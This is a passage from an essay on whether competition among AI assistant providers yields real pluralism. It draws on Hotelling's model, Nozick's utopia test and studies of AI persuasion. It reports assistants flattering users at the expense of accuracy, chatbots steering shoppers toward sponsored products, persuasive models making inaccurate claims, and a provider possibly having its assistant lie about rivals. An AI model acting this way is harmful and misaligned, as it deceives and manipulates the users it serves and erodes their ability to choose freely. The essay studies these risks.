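Competition for customers can also make providers more alike, as the economist Harold Hotelling showed in 1929 with a model of two sellers. Suppose that 100 users' views on assisted dying are spread evenly along a scale from 0 to 100. Two sellers charge the same price, and each user picks the assistant closest to her own view. If one seller offers an assistant at 25 and the other at 75, each gets 50 users, and the average user is 12.5 points from her assistant.

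The first seller can get everyone below 70 by moving to 65. The second can then get about 64 users by moving to 64. This continues until both are at 50, where neither can gain by moving. Each has 50 users again, but the average user is now 25 points from her assistant, twice as far as before.

A third seller upsets this balance. It can enter at 52 and take the 49 users above 51, leaving the first two to share the other 51. One of those two then does better by moving to 48, where it gets 49 users and leaves only two for the seller still at 50. That seller has to move as well, and the moves never end. Users get more variety, but from assistants whose values keep changing. In practice, the cost of retraining a model would slow these changes.

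Personalisation solves the problem more neatly. If both sellers can match the assistant to each user, every user gets exactly what she wants. The sellers are then identical, and each decides how wide a range of settings to offer. If both offer only settings from 20 to 80, the 40 users with views outside that range get an assistant that is, on average, 10 points from what they want.

### What keeps them apart

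The two sellers met in the middle because every user took one assistant or the other, however little she liked it. Now suppose nobody will use an assistant more than 30 points from her own view. If both sellers stay at 50, they lose the 40 users at the ends and get 30 each. If one seller moves to 30, it gets 40 users, and its rival then does best by moving to 70. Each then has 50 users, and neither gains by moving. The average user is 13 points from her assistant, about half as far as when both sellers stood at 50.

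So providers have more reason to differ when people are willing to go without AI. The translator who can't earn a living without an assistant will accept one with middle-of-the-road values if she has to. If most people come to depend on AI as she does, providers may have less reason to cater for unusual views.

National markets also encourage providers to differ. Baidu and Alibaba seem to have built for different customers, and China's rules push its providers to differ more from American ones but less from each other. But *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that adapting and auditing a model for a language is costly and that the returns are unlikely to be the same everywhere. For example, a provider has much more reason to get its answers right for Spanish speakers than for Icelandic speakers.

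Founders' opinions can also affect the values a provider offers. Grok, which runs on xAI's own models, is the best-known example of a product sold on its values. The company's leaders promoted it as an alternative to assistants they considered "woke". Timoneda recounts that an early audit in 2023 found that Grok leaned left, and xAI promised to make it more neutral. By 2025, its answers to a fixed set of questions had moved to the right. A provider that wants to offer different values may therefore need to counteract the leanings of the text its models were trained on. Grok has found a substantial audience. In the main sample of Awan and colleagues, 15 percent of the 237 people had used it in the previous six months.

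Other products of this kind are much smaller. The German project OpenGPT-X built Teuken, a model with 7 billion parameters, to reflect European values better than models centred on English do. Buyl and colleagues found that its answers in French and Spanish differed clearly from other models' answers, so it seems to have achieved something distinctive. Magisterium AI, the Catholic assistant, comes from the company Longbeard. Awan and colleagues included neither product in their comparison of seven assistants. People who want such a product can have one, but most users still choose among the general assistants.

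### Does a new set of instructions make a new association?

Many small providers will rent or download somebody else's model and adapt it. Whether this produces a different association in Nozick's sense depends on how much of the assistant's behaviour the adaptation controls.

A company that builds on another provider's model can still control a great deal of its own model's outlook. The Saudi company SILMA AI built its Arabic model on Google's open model Gemma. In the study by Buyl and colleagues, Silma was among the models furthest towards conservative nationalism, while Google's own Gemini was near the opposite end. The languages of the questions probably explain part of that gap, and Gemma and Gemini are different models, but starting from Google's work clearly didn't commit SILMA AI to Google's outlook.

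SILMA AI trained its model further, which changes a model more deeply than instructions do, but instructions alone also have a strong effect. Timoneda cites research in which a persona written into the system prompt determined the answers to political questionnaires, regardless of the model. When Huang and colleagues told four models which value to follow, the models picked the matching action 89 percent of the time, and slightly less often when told to act as a person who held that value.

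Instructions work less well on questions that their author didn't foresee. Suppose a Catholic school and a secular charity rent the same model and give it opposite instructions about euthanasia. They will get different answers on that subject. But neither has given it instructions about estimating how many people a new shelter would help, and Betley and colleagues give both reason to worry that the original model's values will influence the estimate. If both ask for one, they may get the same biased number without knowing it.

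It therefore makes sense to treat the two assistants as separate associations on subjects where their instructions change the answers, and as one on everything else. *Model Plurality*, a position paper, argues for variety at every stage, including data, model design and training method. Such variety would make providers' mistakes more independent, but few groups could afford it. A church that mainly wants sound answers about doctrine may be content with a shared model, while a country that relies on AI for its courts and hospitals has better reason to want one built separately.

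### How much difference is enough?

Market pluralism requires that each person have an acceptable assistant for the questions she cares about, and enough acceptable alternatives that she can leave. Assistants don't have to differ on everything, or as much as possible, to meet this requirement. The differences need not be political. Laukkonen and colleagues note that some people may want a system that simply follows instructions, while others want one that holds them to their long-term goals.

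Researchers could measure this by asking a representative sample of people which moral and political questions matter to them and which answers they would accept. They would then put those questions to every available assistant, in the users' languages and in several wordings, and count an assistant as acceptable to a person only if it gave answers that person would accept in nearly every wording. Refusals would need a separate score, because some people want the assistant to decline and others don't. The result would be the share of people with at least one acceptable assistant. It would not show whether the providers' commercial aims differ enough to meet the market alignment condition.

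In the town of 100, five providers that all suit only the 60 would score 60 percent. If two suited the 60, two suited the 30 and one suited the ten, the score would be 100 percent. A republican would count only people with at least two acceptable providers, which lowers the second market's score to 90 percent, because the ten have only one. If the two providers that suit the 30 rent the same model, and its owner could change both assistants at once, they should count as one, and the score falls to 60 percent.

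## Does staying with a provider show approval?

Counting the people who have an assistant they find acceptable takes their standards as given, but an assistant can help form those standards. Nozick's test has the same weakness. As Bader points out, it depends only on whether members would rather be elsewhere now, so a community can pass either by satisfying its members' existing wants or by brainwashing them into wanting what it offers.

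Suppose a provider has 100 users, and 20 of them wish its assistant were franker. The provider can make the assistant franker for those 20, or have it persuade them over some months that frankness is unkind. Either way, all 100 end up content, so the provider passes a test based on whether its users are content.

Most people would hate the idea of anybody brainwashing them, but Bader explains that the test can't use this to rule out brainwashing, because it counts only wishes about which community to belong to. A man brainwashed by a sect may wish it had never happened and still not want to live anywhere else.

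In Nozick's theory of property, whether someone is entitled to a house depends on how she got it. Bader notes that the utopia chapter has no similar rule about how members of real communities may acquire their preferences.

### Asking an assistant about its rivals

An assistant is well placed to shape what its user wants. She may talk with it every day about her work, family and beliefs, and may also ask it whether a rival assistant would suit her better. Nozick's carpenter would be in a similar position if he had to learn about other communities from his own community's recruiter. Betley and colleagues found that a model's answers can favour the company that made it, which gives her some reason to worry.

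*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested a similar conflict of interest in shopping. When a chatbot tried to sell sponsored products, about 61 percent of participants chose one. When the researchers labelled those products and warned participants in advance, 55.5 percent still did, a difference that chance could explain. Participants the chatbot had tried to persuade valued their choices at least as highly as those it had not, so a customer satisfaction survey would have found nothing wrong.

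A good record makes an assistant more persuasive. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), some participants got feedback on whether an assistant's earlier advice had been right. An assistant that had been helpful then persuaded people in 67 percent of conversations, although they had on average been 95 percent confident in their own answers. A user who has had a year of sound tax advice from her assistant has good reason to trust it, but that trust could also let it mislead her about its rivals.

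### How far AI systems move people's views

The largest experiments are about politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The models moved them 9.4 points on average, compared with a control group. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, and would move those who had disagreed at the start 26.5 points.

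The models persuaded mainly by filling their messages with factual claims, and the more persuasive ones tended to be less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was instructed to argue from information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Giving a model information about the person it was talking to increased persuasion by less than half a point on average, so an assistant can influence a user without having much information about her.

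In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in experiments with 6,923 people. The systems beat 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had picked the issues and prepared for about eight hours. The advantage disappeared when the AI had to match the length and speed of human messages. Participants were bad at noticing falsehoods, since whether they thought a persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate.

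All these models were instructed to persuade, unlike an ordinary assistant. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) tested six leading models without such instructions. They had 4,088 Americans either discuss policy proposals with the models or, in a control group, talk about travel. The policy discussions still shifted opinions, though less than in the experiments where models were instructed to persuade. About 44 percent of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views.

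An assistant can also influence someone who only wants help with her writing. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that favoured one side, and it affected both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests this happens because people who write with AI stop searching their own memories for ideas and instead judge and develop the ones it offers.

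These experiments changed opinions about policy and society. They didn't test whether an assistant could make its users content with the assistant itself, which Nozick's test would not detect. Research on flattery comes closer to testing this.

### Users who prefer flattery

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a quarrel from their own lives with an assistant that either endorsed what they had done or didn't. Those whose actions it endorsed rated themselves 25 percent more in the right than the others did, and were 10 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise mend things. They also rated its answers 9 percent higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

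Many users already have a mildly flattering assistant. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared an ordinary OpenAI model with versions told to put accuracy first or to flatter. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version was right 82 percent of the time, the ordinary one 60 percent and the most flattering one 9 percent. About 400 people then used these assistants to discuss policy or get feedback on emails. Participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. But they liked the flattering versions no better than the ordinary one, and flattery made no clear difference to how often they changed their opinions.

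Users show a similar preference in real conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations that could weaken their control over their own beliefs and decisions. But the ratings applied to whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply.

Flattery differs from brainwashing because it mostly satisfies a wish people already have, but they have other wishes too. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. A user can sincerely want the truth and still rate a truthful answer lower. If she then stays with the flattering provider, her choice reflects one of her preferences and goes against another.

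### How long the effects last

Most of the effect of a single conversation fades. A month after the 2025 political experiments, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained. Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with people five to ten months after they had talked with AI systems or human persuaders. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

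Some effects of using a chatbot, however, last for weeks or months. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a small experiment, a chatbot still influenced people's moral judgements two weeks later. In *Directional AI Advice* (2026), some patients had access to a chatbot around a medical visit. This still affected the tests they received at other visits three to six months later, although their access had ended. Either one conversation had changed what they asked doctors for, or they had since consulted other AI tools.

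The best evidence on repeated use of AI assistants covers only four weeks. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked with a model for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers adjusted the model's internal workings to make it behave like a friend to some people and more coolly to others. At first, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet users of the friendly versions grew sadder each week about conversations ending, and by the end they were keener on having an AI companion in future. Neither their emotional health nor their social lives had improved.

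About 23 percent of participants came to want their model more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that giving 23 people a friendly model instead of a cool one would add one person to this group. People in this group might well stay with a provider, and they would then count as satisfied under Nozick's test.

Nobody knows what months or years of use would do. Suppose one conversation moves someone 10 points on a 100-point scale, and 40 percent of that shift remains after a month. If she has one conversation a month and each adds 10 points, the effect eventually reaches nearly 17 points after each conversation and falls to about 7 before the next. Daily conversations can't all add 10 points, because the total would soon exceed 100. Later ones must add less, and whether daily use has a small or very large effect on what people want depends on how much less. *Talk2AI* (2026) offers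 researchers a collection of repeated conversations with AI, because existing studies provide little evidence about how persuasion develops over time.

### Everyone's preferences come from somewhere

A market pluralist can reply that families, schools and churches also shape what people want, and usually start much earlier. If influence alone disqualified a preference, nobody's approval would count. Kukathas's fisherman didn't choose the religion that gives his life meaning, and it would be insulting to tell him that his contentment isn't real.

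This is a good answer to anyone who objects to influence as such. Critics therefore need a narrower complaint, about influence that deceives people or keeps them from comparing alternatives. That complaint also applies to some parents and churches, but a provider can exert such influence on a much larger scale. If a church wanted its priests to start lying about other churches, many would notice and some would refuse. A provider could, in an afternoon, change what its assistant tells millions of users about its rivals.

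Another reply is that a person who uses several assistants hears from all of them, so no single provider controls what she thinks. This reply works if the providers want different things, as the two drug makers did. But some may be more persuasive than others. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models from four companies on 19,145 people. When the models argued against participants' views on the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved about 17 percent of people to its side and Grok 4 about 11 percent, after allowing for changes in a control group.

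Rival assistants may also influence users in the same direction. The six models Hewitt and colleagues studied came from six companies, yet had strikingly similar effects on people's opinions. Kirk and colleagues' friendly model made people keener on AI companions in general, an influence that competing providers have little reason to counteract. In any case, many users open their second assistant only occasionally.

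Market pluralists may care most about the reply that somebody would have to decide which preferences are genuine. Suppose 1,000 people are content with their assistants, 50 of them only because of manipulation. Officials examine everyone and correctly identify 40 of the 50, but they also wrongly suspect a tenth of the other 950. They would then override the choices of 135 people, 95 of whom really had the assistant they wanted. Officials might also misjudge people on purpose. For example, a government hostile to the Catholic Church could decide that nobody would freely choose Magisterium AI.

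This is a strong argument against letting a state overrule contented users, but a weaker one against laws about what providers do. A court can decide whether a company told its assistant to lie about a competitor without considering what users want. The European Union's AI Act already prohibits harmful manipulation, though officials still have to decide what counts as harmful.

### Repairing the test

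The simplest fix is to count a user's approval only if she knows what rival assistants offer and how her own might be trying to influence her. This is a small change, since Nozick's test already goes wrong when people have false beliefs about which communities would last. Information may also help in practice. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that reading a warning before talking to a persuasive model gave people some protection. But labels and warnings did little for the shoppers who bought sponsored products.

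*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows mathematically that even someone who reasons perfectly can go wrong if her assistant selects what she sees. If it shows her only examples that fit her theory, each one is real and gives her reason to be more confident, but she gets no closer to the truth. So she needs a fair selection of facts, and somebody has to decide what is fair. The repair also assumes that it is better to know about other ways of living than not to. Kukathas's Fatima, who may have no idea that she could live elsewhere, would fail the test, although he considers her free.

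A stricter repair would count a user's approval only if she had recently spent time with other assistants. Contact with political opponents can make people more open to them. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), about two-thirds of Americans who had talked with a chatbot representing the opposing party went on to a chat with the other side, compared with about 60 percent of those who had talked about cats and dogs.

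The trials would have to be long. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, people came to like the less friendly models more over several weeks, so a trial of one afternoon would have favoured the friendly ones too much. Four weeks with a rival assistant is a small burden for most people but a serious one for a monastery that values seclusion, or for parents who chose a religious assistant to keep other voices out of their home. Requiring such trials therefore favours people who like to keep their options open, although the framework was meant for every kind of community.

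Under the most demanding repair, the test is whether the user would still approve after careful reflection, including reflection on how she came to want what she wants. The man in the sect would fail this test if he decided to leave on learning what had been done to him. Hewitt and colleagues use a version of this idea to judge the influence of AI systems. Their standard is the deliberative poll, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups and questions competing experts. Across the 65 proposals, conversations with AI tended to shift average opinion in the same direction as the polls had but, unlike the polls, did not bring Democrats and Republicans closer together.

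Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that this standard is not neutral. Experts choose the reading material, and the method comes from Western liberal democracy, so a Confucian might not accept it. Reflection also changes people. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports an experiment with 400 people in which guided reflection with an AI system made people more willing to accept that they might be wrong, and the change held two weeks later. That may well be an improvement, but the person who approves after reflecting isn't quite the person whose approval was in question. If her own provider's assistant guides the reflection, the original problem returns. The standard also assumes that an examined life is better, and Kukathas wrote about the fisherman to resist that view.

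Bader considers bringing in values more openly. For people who think a good society must meet an objective standard, a community could count as a utopia only if its members endorsed it and it met that standard. This would rule out brainwashing people into accepting a bad community, but not into accepting a good one, unless the standard forbade brainwashing.

Approval could also depend on its history, as ownership does in Nozick's theory of property. A user's contentment would count as approval unless her provider had produced it by forbidden means, such as lying about rivals or hiding that somebody had paid for a recommendation. This repair requires the least of users. Fatima, the fisherman and the monks could all count as approving without learning about other lives or examining their own. But it needs an account of which means are forbidden and why, which Nozick would have to take from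 the theory of rights that he left out of the utopia chapter.
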